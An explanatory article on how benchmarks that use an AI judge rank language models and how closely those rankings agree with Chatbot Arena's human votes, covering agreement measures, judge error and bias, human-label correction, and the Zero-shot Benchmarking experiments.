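# What makes an AI judge's ranking of language models agree with people's ranking

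## How a benchmark with an AI judge ranks models and how its ranking is compared with people's

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks that lets developers and buyers compare models. When every task has a single right answer, as in arithmetic, a short program can grade the answers. But much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a lease, has no single right answer, so somebody has to read the answers and decide which are good. Human readers are slow and expensive, so since 2023 many benchmark makers have used another language model, called the judge, instead. The judge grades the answers of the models being tested, called the systems, and the benchmark combines these grades into a ranking.

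An AI judge's ranking of models is useful only so far as it resembles the one people would have produced. Benchmark makers therefore compare it with a ranking built from human votes and publish how closely the two agree. They have to choose a judge and test questions that give a ranking people would endorse. The judge can be closed, meaning it is available only through its maker's service, or open, with weights that anyone can download and run. The questions can come from real users, experts or another language model.

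### From test questions to a ranking

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark with an AI judge into four parts: the questions, the judge, the form of the judge's verdicts, and the rule that turns those verdicts into one score per system. A benchmark maker can change any part without changing the others.

A benchmark starts with a set of test questions. The first version of Arena-Hard, one of the most widely used sets, has 500 difficult questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, built it by having language models pick good questions from large collections of prompts from the public. Other benchmark makers use synthetic test questions, which a language model called the data generator writes from scratch.

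Every system then answers every question. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), an IBM Research study of AI judges, used the 500 Arena-Hard questions and 63 systems, which makes 31,500 answers to grade.

AI judges give verdicts in two main ways. In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and grades it on a scale. Gera and colleagues tried several scales: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", and a yes-or-no question about whether the response is good. They scored the yes-or-no version by dividing the probability the judge gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", rather than using the word it produced. They also used reward models, which need no such prompt. A reward model is a network trained on examples of human or machine preferences, and it outputs only a single quality score for each answer.

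In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In some benchmarks it gives only a win or loss; in others it gives one of five grades, from much worse to much better. The order of the answers can change the verdict. In early tests from 2023, even GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders in only about two-thirds of cases. Benchmarks therefore usually run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

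The number of verdicts needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of systems. With *m* questions and *n* systems, scoring each answer directly takes *mn* verdicts, while comparing every pair of systems with their answers shown in both orders takes *mn*(*n* − 1). For 500 questions and 63 systems, that is 31,500 verdicts against 1,953,000. To reduce the number, most benchmark makers compare every other system with a single one, called the anchor. This takes about 63,000 verdicts, or half that if the answers are shown in only one order.

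The drawback of this saving is that two systems that both beat the anchor almost every time are hard to tell apart, because each comparison measures only how far a system is from the anchor. Gera and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as their anchor, as Arena-Hard had before them. In November 2026 that model ranked 307th of 427 in the largest ranking by human votes. It would lose nearly every comparison with this year's leading models, so it would barely separate them.

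Aggregation combines the judge's verdicts into one number per system. With direct scores, the obvious choice is the mean, but the median is an alternative. Another is a win rate, which measures how often a system's score beats the others' scores on the same question. These rules can produce different rankings from the same verdicts. Suppose a judge gives one system 90, 90 and 20 on three questions and gives its rival 80 each time. The rival has the higher mean, 80 against 67, but the first system has the higher win rate because it scores higher on two of the three questions.

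For pairwise verdicts many researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each system a positive number, its strength, and takes the chance of a win to depend on the two strengths alone:

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the strength of A and *b* the strength of B. A fitting procedure looks for the set of strengths under which the recorded wins and losses are as probable as possible. If A beats B three times in four, *a* is about three times *b*. If B also beats C three times in four, *b* is about three times *c*, so *a* is nine times *c* and A should beat C nine times in ten, even if the two have never met.

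The main attraction of the Bradley-Terry method is that it can estimate the results of matches that never took place. In a full round robin, where every pair meets equally often, it ranks systems in the same order as the plain win rate, and Gao and colleagues found the two orders mostly identical in their data. When some pairs meet often and others never, easy opponents raise a system's win rate, while Bradley-Terry strengths take the opponents into account.

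The last step is to sort the systems by score. The sorted list is the benchmark's ranking, and it needs something to stand beside.

### The human side: Chatbot Arena

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both a benchmark with an AI judge and a source of human rankings to compare it with. MT-Bench was a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a language model scored the answers. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors voted on models' answers. MT-Bench is now mostly of historical interest because it has so few questions and the models it was made to distinguish are long out of date. Chatbot Arena became the standard human ranking against which AI judges' rankings are compared.

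On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The models' names then appear, and the next prompt goes to new models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking, and a Bradley-Terry model turns them into ratings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. With "style control", the operators add terms to the Bradley-Terry model for features of an answer's presentation, such as its length and formatting. Part of a win can then be attributed to presentation rather than to the strength of the language model.

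The platform has changed hands and names several times, and papers on judges refer to it by whichever name was current.

- LMSYS (2024), the research collective that ran the project with a laboratory at UC Berkeley, dates the launch to May 2023 and at one stage counted more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models.
- In September 2024 the project moved to a website of its own, lmarena.ai, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step towards independence.
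- It later became a company, with a promise from LMArena to stay neutral.
- On 28 January 2026 LMArena became simply Arena. At the time Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users.

Arena also sells an evaluation service, and its customers include the labs whose models Arena ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the service's annualized revenue at $100 million in June.

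On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, which gives an average of about a hundred votes per pair, but the votes are spread very unevenly. Alpaca 13B, an early 2023 model in 416th place, has almost certainly never faced Gemini 4 Carbon, which is in first place. The Bradley-Terry model compares them indirectly, through chains of other opponents.

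Benchmark makers adopted Chatbot Arena's ranking as their reference mainly because of its size and breadth. When Gao and colleagues wrote, it already drew on more than 1.5 million votes and covered over 100 systems, far more than any panel hired for a single study. Its prompts also keep changing because visitors ask whatever they want. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, another widely used benchmark with an AI judge, both gained their standing partly because their rankings correlate with Chatbot Arena's at around 0.95. The human votes have flaws, both in who casts them and in how model makers use the platform, but no other reference has comparable coverage.

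Arena publishes separate human rankings for many kinds of prompt, so a researcher has to choose which one to compare with the judge's ranking. Gera and colleagues used the votes on English "hard prompts" because those prompts resemble the Arena-Hard questions.

The rules for counting votes change too, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records. Since September 2025 a filter has removed users with statistically odd voting patterns. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and since May it has counted those votes. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat, so Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct each bias. Two studies that compare their judges with "Chatbot Arena" a year apart are therefore using rankings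 made under somewhat different rules.

Some newer rankings on the site are not based only on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, rates models on signals from real working sessions, such as retries and files downloaded. Since October, Arena has also used a language model there to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault, so comparing an AI judge with that ranking would partly mean comparing it with another AI judge. The text ranking comes from people's votes and corresponds to the reference used in the studies from 2024 and 2025.

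In the current table, the leader has a rating of 1,527 and the fifteenth model has 1,493. If the scale follows the convention of chess ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, the leader would win about 55% of its votes against the fifteenth. People's votes barely separate the models near the top, so a judge that reverses two neighbours there makes a much smaller mistake than one that puts Alpaca 13B above Gemini 4 Carbon. The common measures of agreement use only ranks and don't account for how close two models are.

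### Three measures of agreement

For example, people might rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, while a judge ranks them A, C, B, E, D.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Five systems make ten pairs. The judge orders eight of them as people do and reverses two (B with C, and D with E), so its pairwise accuracy is 0.8. A random order would score about 0.5.

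Kendall's tau uses the same count. It subtracts the reversed pairs from the matching ones and divides by the total, which here gives (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Tau runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, with 0 for no relation. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a tau of 0.8 means that the judge and people order nine pairs in ten the same way. When systems share a rank, researchers use a version of tau with an adjusted denominator, and the conversion is no longer exact.

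Spearman's rho works from the distance that each system has moved. With *d* for the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* for the number of systems,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In the example, A keeps its place and the other four systems each move by one. The squared differences sum to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because the formula squares the distances, one large displacement lowers rho more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. A second judge with the order B, C, A, D, E, for instance, also reverses two pairs, A with B and A with C, but it does so by dropping the best system to third place.

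| Judge's order | Reversed pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C B E D | B–C, D–E | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B C A D E | A–B, A–C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Readers comparing papers need to check which measure each one uses. The first judge's ranking scores 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the formula, and a benchmark with a rho of 0.9 may agree with people no better than one with a tau of 0.75.

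The number of systems limits how finely any of these measures can distinguish two judges. Twenty-two systems make 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs, so each pair is worth 0.43 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, and a one-point lead amounts to two or three pairs. Reversals also tend to occur together. A judge that wrongly ranks one system twelfth instead of fifth, but orders the others correctly, reverses seven pairs and loses three points. A small gap between two judges can therefore result from how they rank a single system.

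### Single answers, whole rankings and the strength of a judge

All three measures describe ranking agreement, the match between two orders of systems. Researchers also measure item-level agreement, which is how often a judge, given a pair of answers, picks the one a person marked as better. RewardBench, a widely used test of judges, works this way. It doesn't require knowing which system wrote which answer.

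The two kinds of agreement can differ because an item-level score counts a judge's errors without recording which systems they favour. Gera and colleagues give the example of a judge that is biased towards one system. It may be right about nearly everything else, and so have a high item-level score, but still put that system in the wrong place. Errors spread evenly over all systems largely cancel in the totals, so a judge that is mediocre at grading single answers can still produce a good ranking. When Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, the better item-level judges were not always better at ranking systems.

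To find out what raises ranking agreement, researchers use ablations. Strictly, an ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, but in work on language models the word also covers replacing one part while keeping the rest fixed. Gao and colleagues show why ablations are necessary. The Arena-Hard paper reported closer agreement with human votes than AlpacaEval had, and credited its choice of questions. But the two benchmarks also differ in the form of the verdict, since AlpacaEval's judge gives a win or loss and Arena-Hard's gives one of five grades. The published figures therefore don't show which difference raised agreement. Running both sets of questions with the same judge, form of verdict and aggregation isolates the effect of the questions.

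Even a well-controlled ablation shows a factor's effect only in the setting tested. If a form of verdict works well for large judges but hurts small ones, a test with one large judge will show only the benefit. Some studies therefore test every judge with every set of questions or every form of verdict, which requires many more runs but shows when the effect of one factor depends on another.

Most people would expect the judge's strength to matter most, but it is also the least well-defined factor. A "stronger" judge can mean one with more parameters, the learned numbers inside the network. It can also mean a model that is more capable in general, as measured by a ranking like Arena's or by ordinary benchmarks, or one that does well on tests of judging such as RewardBench. These qualities often occur together, since the larger model within a family is usually more capable.

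In experiments by Gera and colleagues, several reward models with only 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as far larger language models, although reward models cannot hold a conversation and have almost no general ability. Parameter count is also hard to use for comparing judges because the makers of most closed models do not publish it. Claims that agreement grows with the size of the judge therefore rest almost entirely on open judges, and comparisons of open with closed judges have to use general ability or tests of judging instead.

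## Why a judge that errs on single answers can still rank models correctly

A judge that disagrees with people on one comparison in five can still put two closely matched systems in the right order nine times out of ten if its errors fall equally on both systems. A judge that makes the same number of errors can get the order wrong if they fall more often on one system, and using more questions then makes the wrong order more likely.

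### Random errors shrink a lead

Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on a share *p* of questions. The judge reverses their verdict at random with probability *e*, whichever system they preferred, so its item-level agreement is 1 − *e*. A wins a question if people prefer A and the judge gets it right, or if people prefer B and the judge gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

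A's expected win rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = 0.5 + (*p* − 0.5)(1 − 2*e*)

The errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2*e*. At *p* = 0.55, A leads by 5 points with a perfect judge, by 3 points at *e* = 0.2 and by 1.5 points at *e* = 0.35. The lead disappears only at *e* = 0.5, where the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss.

With 500 independent questions, the measured win rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Variation of that size almost never reverses a 5-point lead, but it often reverses a lead of 1.5 points.

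| Error rate *e* | A's expected win rate | Chance of the right order, 500 questions | Questions needed for a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.99 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.91 | about 1,400 |
| 0.35 | 51.5% | 0.75 | about 5,600 |

The number of questions needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2*e*)². More questions can therefore make up for a weak judge's random errors, though it may take a great many.

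A judge also orders two systems more reliably when the gap in quality between them is larger. If people prefer A on 70% of questions, even the judge with *e* = 0.35 gets the order right more than 99 times in 100. A benchmark that ranks sixty systems of very different quality contains many pairs this easy to order, so a weak judge can reach a high Kendall's tau on it and still rank the top systems unreliably.

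Some of a judge's error is random. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini flipped 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1, a setting at which a model picks its words partly at random. Asking the same judge several times can average out this error, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated verdicts add little when their errors are correlated. This matters less for a ranking, because an error that the judge makes every time it sees a question still averages out over many questions, provided such errors hurt models A and B equally often.

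### Bias can reverse it

Now keep the error rate at 0.2 and add a bias of 4 points in favour of B. A's expected win rate falls from 53% to 49%, and B comes out ahead although people prefer A. The total number of errors need not change. Out of 500 questions, people prefer A on 275 and B on 225:

| | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins wrongly given to B | 55 | 65 |
| B's wins wrongly given to A | 45 | 35 |
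| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| A's wins according to the judge | 265 | 245 |

Both judges have an item-level agreement of 80%, so they would score the same on a test such as RewardBench. But with 500 questions, the biased judge has only a one-in-three chance of ranking the models correctly. The chance falls to 8% with 5,000 questions and is practically zero with 50,000, because more questions bring the measured win rate closer to the wrong value.

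A bias reverses the order if it is larger than the lead that remains after random errors. At *e* = 0.35 that lead is 1.5 points, so a bias of 2 points reverses the order. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives the same kind of condition for a judge that grades two versions of an AI agent separately. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured gap shrinks but keeps its sign.

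A stronger judge can improve a ranking by making fewer random errors and by having less bias. Random errors average out over many questions, so a benchmark maker can reduce their effect by adding questions instead of using a better judge, but adding questions doesn't reduce bias.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, stronger judges were less biased towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position, but neither bias disappeared. Position bias does little harm to a ranking if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Length bias is more serious because some systems consistently write longer answers than others.

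A judge's preference counts as a bias only if the people who produced the human ranking don't share it. On one set of machine-written summaries, people tended to score longer summaries higher. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* corrected for length on this set, and the share of the best summaries recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The judge shared the raters' preference for length, so the correction removed useful information.

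Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) calculated the largest possible bias in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. A judge with item-level agreement *r* can score a system up to 1 − *r* too high or too low. At 80% agreement, two systems' true scores must differ by more than 40 points to guarantee that the judge orders them correctly. Guaranteeing the correct order for systems one or two points apart requires agreement of about 99% or more. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors help one system and hurt the other. A bias that raises or lowers every system's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

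The same researchers compared biased and random errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They first replaced the answer key with answers from a language model, Llama 3 70B, which were right 79% of the time. The order of the ten best systems changed a lot. When they instead used an artificial key that was right only 60% of the time, with its wrong answers chosen at random, the order barely changed.

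The less accurate key did better because a language model's mistakes are not random. If a system correctly answers questions that the judge gets wrong, the judge's key marks those answers wrong, even though they make the system better. When there are only two possible answers and every system is right wherever the judge is right, the key completely reverses the true order. Judges of open-ended answers don't grade against a key of their own, so this effect is probably weaker in chatbot benchmarks.

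Recent tests with real judges have also found large reversals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. In one of Li's tests, on customer-service agents, a judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Across 48 judge set-ups, Gera and colleagues found that those with more bias towards particular systems tended to produce worse rankings.

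### Repetitive questions count for less

The figures above assume independent questions. But if A is better than B at one question about French cooking, it is probably better at the next one too, so the second question adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With *n* questions in all, *m* on each topic, and a correlation *r* between the results of two questions on the same topic,

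effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of questions equals the actual number when *r* = 0, and falls to the number of topics when *r* = 1, since all the questions on a topic then give the same result.

With a correlation *r* of 0.3, 500 questions spread evenly over 50 topics have an effective number of 500/3.7, or about 135. Even with a perfect judge, the chance of ordering A and B correctly falls from 0.99 to 0.88. Adding ten more questions to each topic raises the effective number only to 149, whereas using those 500 questions to cover 50 new topics would raise it to 270. A topic never counts as more than 1/*r* independent questions, here 3.3, however many questions it has.

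This is a particular risk with synthetic test questions. A data generator can easily write thousands of them, but if they repeat the same few themes, most add little. How much variety helps depends on *r*, which differs between topics and between pairs of systems, so it takes experiments to find out.

The formula also applies to panels of judges, whose errors tend to coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 between judges' scores on two datasets rated by people. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about two independent judges. Adding judges does not remove a bias that they all share.

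### Coverage is a separate matter

A benchmark with varied questions can still rank models differently from people if its mix of topics differs from that of voters' prompts. Suppose a fifth of voters' prompts are about programming, and people prefer model A to model B on 65% of those and 45% of the rest. A wins 49% of votes overall, so B is narrowly ahead. If half of the benchmark's questions are about programming, A wins 55% overall on the benchmark, and even a perfect judge with unlimited questions would put A first.

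Poor coverage therefore acts like a bias and doesn't average out. Coverage also doesn't depend on the effective number of questions. A thousand very different programming problems can measure programming ability precisely and still be a poor measure of what voters reward. Fifty prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena have the right mix on average, but they are too few to separate models of similar quality.

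If adding more varied questions raises ranking agreement, the cause could be less noise or better coverage. Adding questions with the same mix as before can help tell these apart, because it reduces noise without changing coverage.

Researchers often have to assume that the judge's questions are similar enough to the voters' prompts. Gera and colleagues had to assume this of the Arena-Hard questions because they had neither the voters' prompts nor the answers the voters saw.

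### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can estimate a judge's bias by grading some of the answers themselves. In prediction-powered inference, a standard method for this, the judge grades a large number of a system's answers and people grade a small random sample of them. The benchmark maker then adjusts the judge's overall average by the average difference between people's scores and the judge's in the sample. If the judge's overall average is 0.70 and people's scores in the sample average 0.06 lower than the judge's, the corrected score is 0.64. This removes the bias on average, but the correction is uncertain because the sample is small.

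Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels such methods can save:

savings factor ≤ 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores of a system's answers. A savings factor of 2 means that 100 human labels plus the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 200 human labels alone. The limit applies to any unbiased estimate that uses only yes-or-no scores and not the content of the questions. It holds even if the judge grades infinitely many answers.

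In the example of A and B, the judgments of the judge that errs at random on 20% of questions have a correlation of about 0.6 with people's, so the factor is at most about 1.6. For the judge that errs on 35%, the factor is at most about 1.1.

With enough questions, either of these judges can find the right order without any human labels, but only because neither is biased. A benchmark maker can't know that a judge is unbiased without checking, and checking can take as many labels as grading the system directly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have high agreement and no bias and still save no human labels.

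Their main theorem covers judges that are weaker than the system they grade. If the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5 and the savings factor is at most 2. For example, if a system gets 90% of answers right and a judge grades 85% of its answers correctly, the judge makes more mistakes than the system, and those mistakes obscure the few failures the judge is supposed to find. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on the savings factor rises to 4.

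The theorem treats agreement and score as comparable measures of ability, which makes sense only when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. It also often doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons between close systems, where a system may win only 55% of the time, less than the judge's 80% agreement. The general limit still holds for these comparisons. If the two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the factor exceeds 2 only when agreement is above about 85%.

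In their experiments the factor usually stayed below 2, including for all six systems that GPT-4 judged on MT-Bench. On MMLU, with yes-or-no scores, it rose above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling each MMLU subject separately rarely raised it above 2. The researchers expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

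Later work has mostly confirmed that the savings are small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, then corrects for the distortion they cause. When the two rates are equal, the correction beats using the same labels alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. On Chatbot Arena votes involving Alpaca 13B, none of seven judges was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

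This method is attractive because one set of error rates could serve every system, but that works only if the rates are the same for all of them. In Fiedler's biology test, using shared rates increased the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. When Li used error rates from an old version of a coding agent to correct the score of the new version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Each new system therefore needs its own human labels.

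Li also extended the savings limit to cases where people grade both versions on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings that combine a judge with a continuing stream of human votes, and proves that a ranking platform must keep collecting them unless the judge is perfect.

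Correcting a judge with human labels can make its ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six early chatbots, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons to correct each judge. The correction raised the share of trials in which Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the full human order from 0% to 37%. But it lowered GPT-4.1's share from 86% to 46%, because the noise from the small human sample outweighed the reduction in bias. With labels for 40% of the comparisons, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

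## Zero-shot Benchmarking: seven judges crossed with seven generators of test questions

Collecting human labels to improve a ranking costs much more than changing the model that judges the answers or the model that writes the questions. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) varied both models in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*. Seven language models each wrote a set of 500 questions, and the same seven each judged the answers to every set. This gave 49 benchmarks per language, and they compared the ranking from each one with Chatbot Arena's in English, Chinese, French and Korean.

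Zero-shot Benchmarking concludes that open models can both generate test questions and judge the answers, that the size of the judge is crucial, and that judges do better on questions written by their own model family. Its figures support the claim about open models well, but the evidence on size is more mixed, and there is little evidence of a family effect.

### Writing the questions and scoring the answers

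The method needs no existing questions, only two prompts. The first is an instruction to the data generator to write a question that will reveal chatbots' strengths and weaknesses. It has blanks for the topic, subtopic, difficulty, style and length, and the imagined writer's background and writing skill. The possible values allow 9,832,320 combinations. One of the resulting English questions is written as a message from a child who wants to know the "most FUNNEST" place in Sydney at 3 a.m. Topics range from patents to dating, but the researchers counted no coding questions among Claude's 500 English questions, while coding makes up half of Arena-Hard.

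The second prompt instructs the judge to score a single answer from 1 (inadequate) to 6 (outstanding) for accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance, with a written explanation. It also states that a long answer is not necessarily a good one and that any answer in the wrong language gets a 1. A system's final score is its mean over the 500 questions.

In the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, both wrote the questions and judged the answers. The English question set cost about $5 to make, compared with $500 for Arena-Hard. Claude judged answers from 22 systems in English and Chinese, 12 in French and 13 in Korean. All are open-weight, and those tested in English range from about 1 billion to 104 billion parameters.

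Pombal and colleagues list every system's place in both rankings, so readers can recount the agreement. In English, the benchmark reverses 33 of the 231 pairs, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.857. Three systems account for about half of the reversals:

- Llama 3.1 70B is second with voters but ninth on the benchmark.
- Qwen2 72B is tenth with voters but fifteenth on the benchmark.
- InternLM2.5 20B is thirteenth with voters but seventh on the benchmark.

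Leaving out Llama 3.1 70B alone would raise the agreement to 0.876. In the other three languages, that model and the older Llama 3 70B also rank lower on the benchmark than with voters. Random errors would not produce such a regular pattern, so either Claude's judgments or its questions put these two models at a disadvantage.

### The judge matters more than the question writer

The other six models are open: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 billion (3B) to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of every combination in English, with data generators as rows and judges as columns.

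| Questions by | Claude | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.853 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.814 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Llama 70B | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.628 | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.729 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.684 | 0.662 | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.729 |
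| Qwen 14B | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.765 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.654 | 0.710 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.814 | 0.759 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.772 |
| **Average** | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.683 | 0.694 | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.753 |

The figure for Claude as both judge and question generator, 0.853, is one pair lower than the 0.857 from the published ranks. Pombal and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

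The averages for the best and worst judges differ by 11 points, or about 26 of the 231 pairs. For data generators the gap is less than 5 points, or about 11 pairs. In English, a poor choice of judge therefore lowers agreement with people's ranking more than a poor choice of data generator does.

Among the Qwen judges, average agreement rises by about 23 pairs between 3B and 32B and then stops rising. The pattern is less clear on Claude's questions alone, where the 3B judge beats the 7B and 14B judges, and the 32B judge beats the 72B judge by eight pairs. Averaging over seven sets of questions removes some of these chance differences.

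The best open judge, Llama, is as good as the closed one, Claude. Llama's average over the seven question sets is higher by less than half a pair. Claude is clearly ahead on the questions it wrote, where it orders 197 pairs correctly and Llama orders 189. On the other six sets Llama is slightly ahead, with an average of 0.791 against Claude's 0.783.

A benchmark maker can also do without closed models. When Qwen 72B writes the questions and Qwen 32B judges the answers, the benchmark orders 192 pairs correctly, only five fewer than with Claude in both roles. This is the best of 36 all-open combinations, so some of its success is probably luck. Qwen 72B in both roles orders 189 correctly.

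Pombal and colleagues reworded the question-writing prompt twice and made a new benchmark with each version. Across the three English benchmarks, pairwise accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.009, or about two pairs. A gap of two or three pairs between single cells of the grid could therefore easily be noise.

The averages are steadier, but not as steady as averages over seven separate experiments would be. Each judge ranks the same 22 systems on all seven sets of questions and is compared with the same human ranking, so a judge that misplaces one system can lose agreement on every set. The rise of 23 pairs from Qwen 3B to 32B is still far too large to dismiss as noise, but the differences between Claude, Llama and the two largest Qwen judges are at most three pairs and could be noise.

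### Size is a poor guide in other languages

The next table averages each judge's pairwise accuracy over the seven sets of questions in each language. Each pair of models accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy on one set in English and Chinese, 1.3 in Korean, which has only 78 pairs, and 1.5 in French, which has 66.

| Judge | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
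| Claude | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| Llama 70B | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.778 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.683 | 0.774 | 0.688 | 0.626 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.694 | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.749 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.737 | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.784 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.824 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.784 | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.784 |

The 3B judge is the worst in every language. Above that size, the order changes from one language to the next. In Chinese, the 7B judge has the highest average of all seven judges, including Claude, and it beats the 72B judge on every set of questions, by about six pairs on average. In Korean, the 14B and 32B judges tie for first place, about three pairs ahead of the 72B judge. In French, the 72B judge leads the 32B judge by about three pairs.

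The results suggest that a 3B judge is too small, that a 32B judge is large enough to be competitive in all four languages, and that going from 32B to 72B brings no consistent gain. This is a safer reading than Pombal and colleagues' claim that open judges perform well from 14B upwards, especially in Chinese and Korean. In Chinese, 7B is enough, and in English the 14B judge is 11 pairs behind the 32B one.

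Oddly, the same 7B judge is nearly the worst in English and the best in Chinese. This may be partly due to the rule about answers in the wrong language. If some systems often reply to Chinese questions in English, even a small judge can spot this and give them a 1. Llama 3 70B, for example, is sixteenth with Chinese-language voters but last on the Chinese benchmark. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why the 7B judge beat larger ones.

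The highest figure in any of the grids is 0.939, for Llama judging Claude's French questions. The Claude judge scores 0.848 on the same questions, a difference of six pairs (62 against 56). No other French combination gets more than 57 pairs right, and Llama averages 55 on the other six sets. Llama is probably a good judge of French, since it also has the best average, but not as good as 0.939 suggests.

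### A weak judge can write useful questions

Averaging the grids the other way, over judges, gives a figure for each data generator.

| Questions by | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.774 | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.813 |
| Llama 70B | 0.729 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.542 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.740 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.729 | 0.826 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.765 | 0.840 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
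| Qwen 32B | 0.759 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.804 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.772 | 0.829 | 0.786 | 0.802 |

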